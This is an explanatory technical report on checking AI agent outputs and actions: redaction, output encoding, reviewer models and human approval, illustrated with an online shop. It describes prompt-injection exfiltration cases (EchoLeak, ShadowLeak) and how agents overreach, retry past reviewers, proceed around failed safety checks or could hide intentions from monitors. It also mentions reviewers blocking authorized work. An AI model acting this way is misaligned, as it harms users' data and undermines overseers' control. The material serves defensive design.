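Dong and colleagues asked five models to prepare a product offer using a made-up customer profile. In most sessions, a planted memo claimed that the customer's age, gender, income and occupation were required. The models copied at least one of these into the tool call in 60 of 120 sessions. Under the strictest privacy instructions, they still did so in 8 of 30. The test was small and the tool calls never ran, but it shows that telling the model what to withhold isn't reliable.

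The tool had fields for all four values, so the call would have passed a schema check. A filter that checks only the model's prose would have missed the leak too. Databricks' output checks have this gap because they inspect the assistant's text but not the payloads of tool calls.

A better check specifies which data may go into each field, from which source, for which purpose and to which recipient. The shop can also have ordinary code fill in the courier's name and address fields from the order record, so the model only has to supply the order number and doesn't need the address.

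### What to do with a fragment

The options are deletion, masking, reversible placeholders and blocking the whole output. Here is what each does to the instruction "Refund Priya Nolan, not Omar Haddad":

| Treatment | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Refund, not." | The reader can't tell that something is missing, or what |
| Masking | "Refund [NAME], not [NAME]." | Different people look the same |
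| Reversible placeholders | "Refund [NAME_1], not [NAME_2]." | The program has to protect a table of the real values |
| Blocking | Nothing | The recipient loses the harmless text too |

Masking is usually better than deletion because it shows that something was removed. Partial masking, such as keeping the last four digits of a card number, lets a customer recognize the card without exposing the full number.

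Reversible placeholders work best when a later step needs the real value. The program replaces each sensitive value before the text reaches the model, and stores the original where the model can't read it. The model works with a placeholder such as "[EMAIL_1]", and the mail service swaps the real address back in before sending. Only approved destinations should be able to do the swap. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to send the placeholder somewhere else, and the program would fill in the secret.

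None of these makes text anonymous, because the remaining details may still identify someone. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymization.

Blocking the response is simplest, and Databricks' checks fail closed. But if the developer has turned on full logging, the log stores the blocked response unredacted. A log is also a downstream system, so it needs its own redaction and access rules.

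### Encoding for the destination

Redaction does nothing about text that is harmless to read but dangerous to execute. How to follow OWASP's advice to encode output for its destination depends on where the output goes:

- **Web pages.** A browser treats `<` as the start of a command. Escaping replaces it with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an ordinary `<`.
- **Database queries.** The developer writes the query with a gap, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`, and sends the value separately as a parameter. A name like O'Brien can't break the query, and neither can a value that contains SQL commands.
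- **Shell commands.** The program passes the command's name and its arguments as a list, such as `["grep", "--", text, "orders.txt"]`, instead of joining them into one line for the shell to interpret. Symbols that would normally start a second command then have no special meaning. The `--` stops `grep`, a search tool, from mistaking text that begins with a hyphen for an option.
- **Chat windows.** The program removes images that load by themselves, and removes links or shows their full addresses as plain text.

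Encoding should happen at the last step before the destination, because each destination needs a different kind. If the shop escapes "Salt & Pepper Mill" for the web and saves the result in its database, a text message to the customer may read "Salt &amp;amp; Pepper Mill".

Query parameters and argument lists protect only the values passed through them. If the model writes the whole query or chooses which program to run, the developer has to set a policy that limits which operations are allowed.

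### EchoLeak: when displaying an answer was an action

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot read that email along with confidential material. Its answer included an image whose web address contained some of that material. The chat window tried to load the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the outsider.

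The employee didn't have to click anything. Copilot's output looked like an informational answer, normally level 0 on the working scale, but displaying it could send company secrets to a stranger, which is level 3.

Microsoft already had a classifier for prompt injection, a filter for links, and a list of sites from which the chat window could load content. The researchers got past all three. The filter missed some link formats, and the list was too broad. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers.

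Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). GCVE (2025) classifies it as a failure to neutralize output before a downstream component uses it. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), classifies it as command injection. GCVE's label seems to fit better, since the damage happened when the chat window processed the answer.

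The safest fix is to stop the chat window from loading outside images. Similarly, *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon closed a data leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer making links clickable. A shop's chatbot can still show product photos if the program adds them itself from a product number.

Cleaning up the displayed answer doesn't prevent leaks when the agent can visit web addresses itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A planted email contained instructions for the agent to find private data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it didn't have to appear on the user's screen or company network. Preventing this requires checking the web visit as well as the final answer.

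### Side effects

#### Redaction can change what a payload does

Replacing a card number with "[CARD]" violates a schema that requires digits, so the validator stops the payload, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. An edit that leaves the payload valid is worse. If a delivery request has a free-text address field, "[ADDRESS]" fits the schema, and the courier may receive a parcel labelled "[ADDRESS]". Deleting "except Omar Haddad" from an instruction to refund everyone would refund Omar too.

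The program should therefore never run an action after redacting a field the action needs. If it removes something from an optional note, it has to check the edited payload again. Putting sensitive data in the wrong category can also leak it. Hsu and Berlin show a rival detector labeling a German customer's card number as a phone number. A shop that blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers would then send the card number.

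#### Streamed text may appear too soon

Chat windows often show a model's answer in pieces as the model writes it. A detector that reads each piece separately may miss a card number split across two pieces. If the detector reads the full answer only at the end, the customer will have seen the number before it can be removed.

Databricks checks the response before returning it to the client, which delays it. A program can shorten this delay by holding back only the most recent text and releasing it once the detector has processed what follows. The held text has to be longer than the longest fragment the detector looks for, and preferably long enough to include nearby clues. Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers when the clue came before the number, 57% when it came after and 32% when there was none. If the program releases a number before the clue arrives, the detector can't use that clue.

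Releasing answers sentence by sentence is probably good enough for general product questions. Answers that draw on private records should wait for the full check. Automatic image loading should stay off throughout, because an image can load before the check finishes.

#### Paraphrased secrets get through

A pattern for card numbers won't match a number written as "four, followed by fifteen ones". A model can also translate a secret, encode it or spread it over several messages. It can also reveal a secret without repeating it. For example, if a model offers "luxury" products only to customers with high incomes, the offer reveals that a customer's income is high. Dong and colleagues looked for this last kind of leak in two models and didn't find it, but exact matching couldn't have caught such a leak.

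An attacker who controls what the model writes can get around most redaction. Redaction is much better at catching accidental leaks. Keeping secrets away from the model protects them better, for example by leaving card numbers out of the records it reads.

### When to remove a fragment and when to stop

Removing a fragment is fine when the recipient doesn't need it, the rest means the same without it, and there is an innocent explanation for it. Otherwise the program should usually stop the output, because the fragment may be a sign of a larger mistake or an attack.

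| What the check finds | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| The customer's full card number in a summary for staff | Mask all but the last four digits and continue |
| A health detail in an optional note to the courier | Remove it, check the payload again and continue |
| Another customer's address in a reply | Stop, because the agent may have opened the wrong record |
| A missing or redacted address in a delivery request | Stop and get the address from the order record |
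| Customer data in a web address the agent is about to visit | Stop and treat it as a possible attack |
| A working password or access key | Stop, then replace the credential |

A working key should get the strictest treatment because masking it in one output doesn't remove it from the model's input or the logs. But a detector can mistake an example key for a real one. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked for secrets in people's coding conversations with a chatbot, and of the 209 conversations inspected by hand, only 111 contained real ones. The program can hold the output while someone checks whether the key works, since the delay does little harm compared with leaving a live key exposed.

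## Review of consequential actions by models and people

Rules are enough to approve or block most proposed actions, but some actions are fine in one conversation and harmful in another. Suppose a support employee tells the online shop's agent to "clean up the old orders", and the agent proposes deleting 3,000 order records. The employee has permission to delete orders, and all 3,000 records exist and are years old. But the employee may only have wanted to hide them from a list. A general rule about deletions can't determine which the employee meant, so the decision takes judgment.

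A person can make that judgment, and so can a *reviewer model*, a separate model call that judges whether a proposed action should run. Much of the evidence about reviewer models comes from coding agents, which can run any command and so often take actions that no rule covers. Two widely used designs are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the company built auto mode because of *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many harmless requests for approval tend to stop reading them. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests.

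Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may overstep while trying to help, misjudge what the action will affect, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it wasn't seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice. Overstepping is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving. In one case from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

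### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode handles a tool call in one of three ways:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later with version control.
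- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, meaning block or allow, and is told to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the call, the call runs. If it flags the call, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the filter, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

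The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for example if the agent claimed that the user had already approved something similar. It also removes the results of tool calls because planted instructions usually enter through them. The reviewer can normally judge an action without these results. If an agent is about to post passwords to an outside website, for example, the action is wrong regardless of what the agent has just read.

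Because the reviewer doesn't see everything, it can't tell whether an agent that wants to delete "job abc123" looked up that name or invented it, if the user never mentioned it. Anthropic tried showing the reviewer everything, but the reviewer did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

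Review is also harder when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so anything it does can look authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back.

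### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox. In its default setup, the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without review, but it has no network access. It has to request approval for anything else. Auto-review sends these requests to a separate agent instead of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the main agent and the reviewer are separate. The main agent's job is to finish the task, so it is under pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. At launch, the reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning.

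Codex's reviewer sees more than the one in auto mode. According to OpenAI's product guide *Auto-review*, it typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could find out where "job abc123" came from, but it may also read text that an attacker planted. Auto mode's narrower view seems safer for an agent that reads a lot of outside material, and the wider view seems better when most mistakes come from confused names and identifiers.

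### The published error rates

| | Auto mode, March 2026 | Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work stopped | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Leaks and attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

The table doesn't show which reviewer is better, because the companies used different tests. Real overreach is probably harder to recognize than cases written for a test, and auto mode's 17% is the only figure for real harmful actions. The 0.7% for Auto-review covers only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though they considered many of these cases too minor to block.

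In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three.

The sandbox reduced the work most, since about 93% of the actions never needed a judgment. The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were right or how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

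### How the second stage adds misses

Auto mode's second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised misses on real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%, because it examines only calls that the first stage has flagged. It can clear those calls, but it can't catch any that the first stage let through.

Let *f* be the share of harmless calls that the first stage flags, and *m* the share of dangerous calls that it misses. Suppose the second stage upholds a share *a* of the false alarms and wrongly clears a share *b* of the dangerous calls that reach it. For the two stages together:

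false blocks = *f* × *a*

misses = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Auto mode's figures give *a* = 0.4/8.5, or about 5%, so the second stage cleared roughly 95% of false alarms. They also give *b* = (17 − 6.6)/93.4, or about 11%, so the second stage let through about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. For the synthetic leaks, where misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, *b* is only about 4%.

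Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose ten of every 10,000 calls are dangerous:

| | False blocks | Dangerous calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 849 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage avoids about 780 false blocks for every extra dangerous call that it allows. A false block in auto mode usually makes the agent retry once, so this tradeoff is worthwhile if the typical missed call makes a messy but repairable change, and not if it deletes a production database. A developer could therefore let the second stage clear flagged calls at impact levels 1 and 2, but send every flagged level 3 call to a person.

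These estimates come from a small sample of 52 cases. The 17% miss rate means about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The estimate that the second stage wrongly clears 11% is just as uncertain.

#### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the reviewer would treat this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

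Later versions take some of these decisions away from the reviewer. Anthropic's current configuration guide divides the reviewer's rules into hard and soft denials. A user can override a soft denial only by describing the exact action, such as "force-push this branch"; a general request like "clean up the repo" isn't enough. Users can't override a hard denial, which by default covers sending data to outsiders. But the reviewer is still a model reading written rules. For actions that must never run, the guide recommends a deterministic rule that blocks them before the reviewer sees them.

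Other reviewer models err in the opposite direction. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SteerBench-Work, in which models held up authorized work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. Auto mode's first stage also leans towards blocking because it is instructed to. Which error a reviewer makes more often seems to depend heavily on its instructions and design, so a developer should measure both kinds of error after changing the instructions or the design.

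### How well people review

A 17% miss rate should be compared with that of the alternative, which is often a person clicking through prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

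The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 937 of them, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline may be because testers who click quickly get through more requests.

The human testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If they had checked every command after auto mode did, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

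The study probably overstates how careless people are in their own work, because the testers weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Auto mode's 89% was measured on commands that the researchers made clearly dangerous, so it doesn't contradict the 17% miss rate on real overreach.

In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Most permission requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgment when asked about the work as a whole, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach.

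A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analyzed. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the permission request contained too little information for the user to decide.

#### An independent study

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

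| Who decided | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The second row is the most worrying. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, but the participants approved 46% of them. Reducing the number of requests from 18 to 10 didn't make participants noticeably stricter.

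The rules did worst because participants mostly avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A developer therefore can't expect users to write the rules that would protect them.

These participants still stopped far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's sessions were short and the requests described each action in plain language, which may have helped. The actions were also milder, so some approvals may have been sensible. A person might be happy to have $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% of those who reviewed every action themselves let the agent announce publicly that they were traveling.

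### How far to trust these results

Anthropic and OpenAI both measured their own products and benefit if customers let agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic has published more about its reviewer's failures, including the 17% miss rate. It also arranged two outside tests.

In the first, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied.

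In the second, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the models, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models with no reviewer at all. Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already be out of date.

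Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

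There is less independent evidence on the reviewer models themselves. Yan cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. That result fits Anthropic's explanation of why its own reviewer fails.

Both designs also leave some actions unreviewed, and no error rate accounts for these gaps. Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, even though someone may later run the edited code. A narrow permission can also let a command with a harmful argument run before the reviewer sees it. Claude Code has a setting that suspends these permissions for shell commands, but it adds waiting time.

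Attackers can mislead reviewer models too. OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review wrongly approved commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees, and they say it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

Companies have adopted reviewer models quickly despite these limits. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions run by scripts still started in manual mode.

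### When to ask a person

People should get few approval requests, each about something that matters. In a study described below, reviewers who had a clear summary of the evidence took about 33 seconds to decide. At that speed, reviewing all 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot would take more than six and a half hours, while reviewing the three that reached a user would take under two minutes. Nobody is likely to spend hours reading approval requests, so in practice reviewers will be careful only if they get few of them.

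Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend that an agent ask before acting when the change is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the user. A request that comes after a payment has gone out is too late to prevent it. Developers rarely explain where they put these checkpoints. Of the 63 papers and technical documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly described how agents use tools, but only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could step in.

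For the shop, level 3 actions therefore go to a person, even if the reviewer model flags no problem. In Claude Code, a developer can require this review with an "ask" rule, which forces a request for approval before the reviewer model runs. A routine $40 refund can go to the reviewer model alone.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, although people in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The study put one dangerous command in a stream of routine ones. It didn't test someone who gets a single request about a production database and knows why it matters. That person would probably do better, but Yan's results are a reason not to assume so.

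Asking earlier also helps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before they start, as well as ask about individual actions. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people would use this opportunity. If the shop's agent had first replied "I plan to delete 3,000 orders permanently", the employee could have corrected the misunderstanding before any action needed approval.

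The same study found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed pay less attention to its approval requests, perhaps because they feel they are already supervising it. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have no record to check if they missed something.

### What to show them

Approving a request to run `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code is in the file to run, even though the request looks routine. The person reviewing it needs to know what the action will do, and sometimes what happened several steps earlier.

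*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename is ordinary, so a person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

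The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
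| The same facts, with a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A statement of the overall effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", seems to have helped further, but this is much less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with an interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with either version.

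The statement also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues built it from a separate record of what the agent had done, because an agent's own summary could leave out the important step. In a test without people, their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a person would have had no warning about the other 13.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people's decisions depend on the risk and scope of an action and on whether it fits the task, and recommend making it clear whether the action is reversible. A good request for the shop's employee might include the following:

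| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's own words | "Clean up the old orders" |
| The exact action | Permanently delete 3,000 orders from 2019 to 2022 |
| The overall effect | Staff will no longer be able to look up these purchases |
| Whether anyone can undo it | No, the shop has no other copy |
| Why the program is asking | The instruction didn't mention deletion |
| The choices | Delete them, hide them from the list, or do nothing |

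Explaining why the program is asking may help, but this is a guess. Yan's participants saw a neutral description of each action, and Hossain and colleagues also left out any verdict, so neither study shows whether people become more careful when they learn that a reviewer model has objected. The effect seems worth testing, because a person who gets a referred action with no explanation may assume it is routine.

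### After a refusal

Both products normally let the agent try something else after a refusal, though a refusal can end the task. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a substantially safer approach; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Letting the agent try again makes false blocks much less disruptive, but it also gives the agent more chances to get a bad action past the reviewer.

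Retries make a dangerous action more likely to get through, just as trying many wordings helps an attacker. If each version of the action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer that recognizes a deletion once will probably recognize it again, but unlimited retries would still undermine the check.

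Both companies therefore set limits. Auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user to step in, or ends the session if no user is present. OpenAI interrupts Codex after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. The second limit in each product applies even if the agent resets the first count by doing something harmless between attempts.

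These limits are the same for every kind of action. For a level 3 action, one refusal should probably send the case to a person, along with the refused payload and the reviewer's reasons. If the program switches back to ordinary approval requests instead, the most suspicious actions go to someone who may be approving 97% of what they see.

A reviewer can also fail to answer. If the classifier gives no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. When a review times out, Codex sends the agent a message saying so and adding that a timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe. This is useful because the agent can retry the same action after a timeout but should change its approach after a refusal.

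The reviewer sometimes wrongly refuses an action the user wants. In Codex, the user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The shop could let an employee override a refused $90 refund, but not a refused export of customer data.

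A program shouldn't turn such an approval into a permanent rule without asking. Salerno and colleagues point out that someone who approves the same thing repeatedly may just be tired. They also recommend letting people say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If the employee rejects the deletion of 3,000 orders, that answer determines whether the agent should propose deleting fewer or stop deleting orders altogether.

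## Combining the checks in one pipeline

Each check catches mistakes that the others can't, so the shop has to run several of them on the same output. Suppose its support assistant, which helps employees deal with customers, produces two outputs. One is the sentence "Refunds are accepted within 30 days". The other is a refund for order 2207, which cost $48.00:

```json
{"order_id": "2207", "action": "refund", "amount": 480.00,
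 "note": "Customer's card is 4111 1111 1111 1111"}
```

The shop has added an optional note field to its refund schema. It also sells more expensive goods now, so it has raised the limits in its schema and refund policy from $100 to $500. It treats any refund above $200 as level 3.

### The sentence

| Stage | What goes in | Decision | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | The model's response | Plain text, no tool call | The sentence |
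| Grade | The sentence and its destination, an employee's screen | Level 0 | The sentence, marked level 0 |
| Check facts | The sentence and the shop's returns page | The page also gives 30 days | The same sentence |
| Redact and encode | The sentence | Nothing to remove | Text that is safe to display |

The program logs the sentence and the employee reads it. If the returns page had given 14 days, the program would still have shown the sentence, with a warning, because the employee can look up the rule. If the assistant sent its answers straight to customers, the sentence would be level 2, like the Air Canada chatbot's answer, and the program would hold it back because of the mismatch.

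### The refund

The payload doesn't get far on the first attempt:

| Stage | What goes in | Decision | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse and validate | The model's response | Valid JSON that fits the schema | A refund request |
| Grade | The request | Level 3, because it is above $200 | The request, marked level 3 |
| Check facts | The request and the order record | Refuse, because the order cost $48.00 | An error message to the employee |

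Nothing reaches the payment service. But the program stopped before the redaction stage, so the card number is still in the payload. The log would store it unless the program redacts log entries separately.

The employee replies that the customer should get the full price back, and the assistant writes a new payload for $48.00 with the same note.

| Stage | What goes in | Decision | What goes out |
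|---|---|---|---|
| Parse and validate | The model's new response | Fits the schema | A refund request |
| Grade | The request | Level 2 | The request, marked level 2 |
| Check facts | The request and the order record | The amount matches and nobody has refunded the order | The same request |
| Apply policy | The request, the employee's role and the day's refunds | Allow, because support staff can refund up to $50 | The same request |
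| Redact | The request | Mask all but the card's last four digits | A request with an edited note |
| Validate again | The edited request | Still fits the schema; order and amount unchanged | The final payload and its digest |
| Reviewer model | The final payload and the conversation | Matches what the employee asked for | The same payload |
| Approval | A summary of the final payload | The employee approves | An approval for that digest |
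| Execute | The payload, its digest and the approval | The digests match and the order is still unrefunded | A $48.00 refund |

A $48 refund wouldn't normally need a person's approval. The program requires it here because it has just rejected another payload for the same order, and a warning sign can always add a check.

### When a check objects and when it breaks

The first entry in each cell of the table below is what the program does when the check finds a problem. The second is whether the check fails open or closed when it crashes, times out or can't decide.

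| Check | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pass and log; open | Retry; closed | Retry; closed | Retry; closed |
| Facts and business rules | Pass and log; open | Retry; open | Ask; closed | Refuse; closed |
| Policy | Refuse; closed | Refuse; closed | Refuse; closed | Refuse; closed |
| Redaction and encoding | Refuse; closed | Refuse; closed | Refuse; closed | Refuse; closed |
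| Reviewer model | Not used | Not used | Ask; closed | Ask; closed |
| Person's approval | Not used | Not used | Refuse; closed (only if another check asks for approval) | Refuse; closed (always needed) |

Each cell is a minimum based on judgment, not measurement. "Refuse" in the redaction row applies only when the program can't safely remove what it found. Redaction and encoding fail closed even at level 0 because, as EchoLeak showed, just displaying an answer can leak data. If the grader breaks or doesn't recognize a tool, the output counts as level 3.

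Making a pipeline fail closed is harder than it seems. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent programs call a model. One was an optional safety feature in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy. If the model's reply was empty or unreadable, or the request failed, the code returned "allow". Two later guards would have stopped the tool call if the checker had reported an error, but they received an ordinary approval and let it through. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy engine refused a click, but the code that performs clicks never read the refusal.

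Weng and colleagues found that code checked both the model's input and its reply at 82% of the model calls they examined, but only 5.3% of the calls met every requirement the researchers thought applied. The researchers reconstructed those requirements themselves, so the 5.3% figure depends on their standard, but it is still a good reason not to judge a pipeline by its number of checks.

Agents can also work around a broken check. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective steps fail, such as the scan required before a file upload. In 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), the agent then went ahead without the protection. An attacker could cause this kind of failure without touching the agent, for example by using up a scanner's shared request quota. When a program outside the agent enforced the requirement, no run went ahead without the protection.

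But blocking alone left a lot of legitimate work undone. When the scanner or a similar service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks if the program only refused, and 21 of 33 if the program also explained which safe alternatives would satisfy the requirement. *Think Before You Act* describes a gate that gives the agent feedback after the first objection and tells it to consult the user after the second. That limit seems sensible for the shop too.

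A few actions should stay available when the checks are down. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a robot system that refuses ordinary actions if the authorization program fails but still allows a short list of emergency ones, such as stopping or asking a person for help. The shop's list might contain pausing all refunds and disabling a leaked access key. Each entry needs narrow conditions, because an attacker who can break a check could otherwise use the actions on the list.

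### Why the checks run in this order

The program has to parse a payload before grading it, because the grade of a refund depends on the amount. If the payload doesn't parse, the program can't grade it and can only retry or stop.

Fast checks, such as explicit rules, come before slower ones, such as reviewer models. In Chen and colleagues' system, 99% of the decisions made by explicit rules took less than 0.1 milliseconds. *Parallax* (2026) reports a median of 2.1 seconds for a reviewer model, and about 4.8 seconds or more for the slowest 1% of reviews. The reviewer in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) added 1.57 seconds to each step, on top of the agent's own 3.75 seconds.

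*Agent-Sentry* (2026) shows most clearly how much time fast checks can save. Its model judge took 1.2 seconds per call and would have added 2.4 seconds to an average task if it had checked every action. Fast checks settled all but 3.1% of the actions, which cut the average delay to 0.07 seconds. The difference in speed is larger when the slow step is an investigation. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), an agent took 175 seconds on average to review an account, while the rules that made the final decision took 21 milliseconds.

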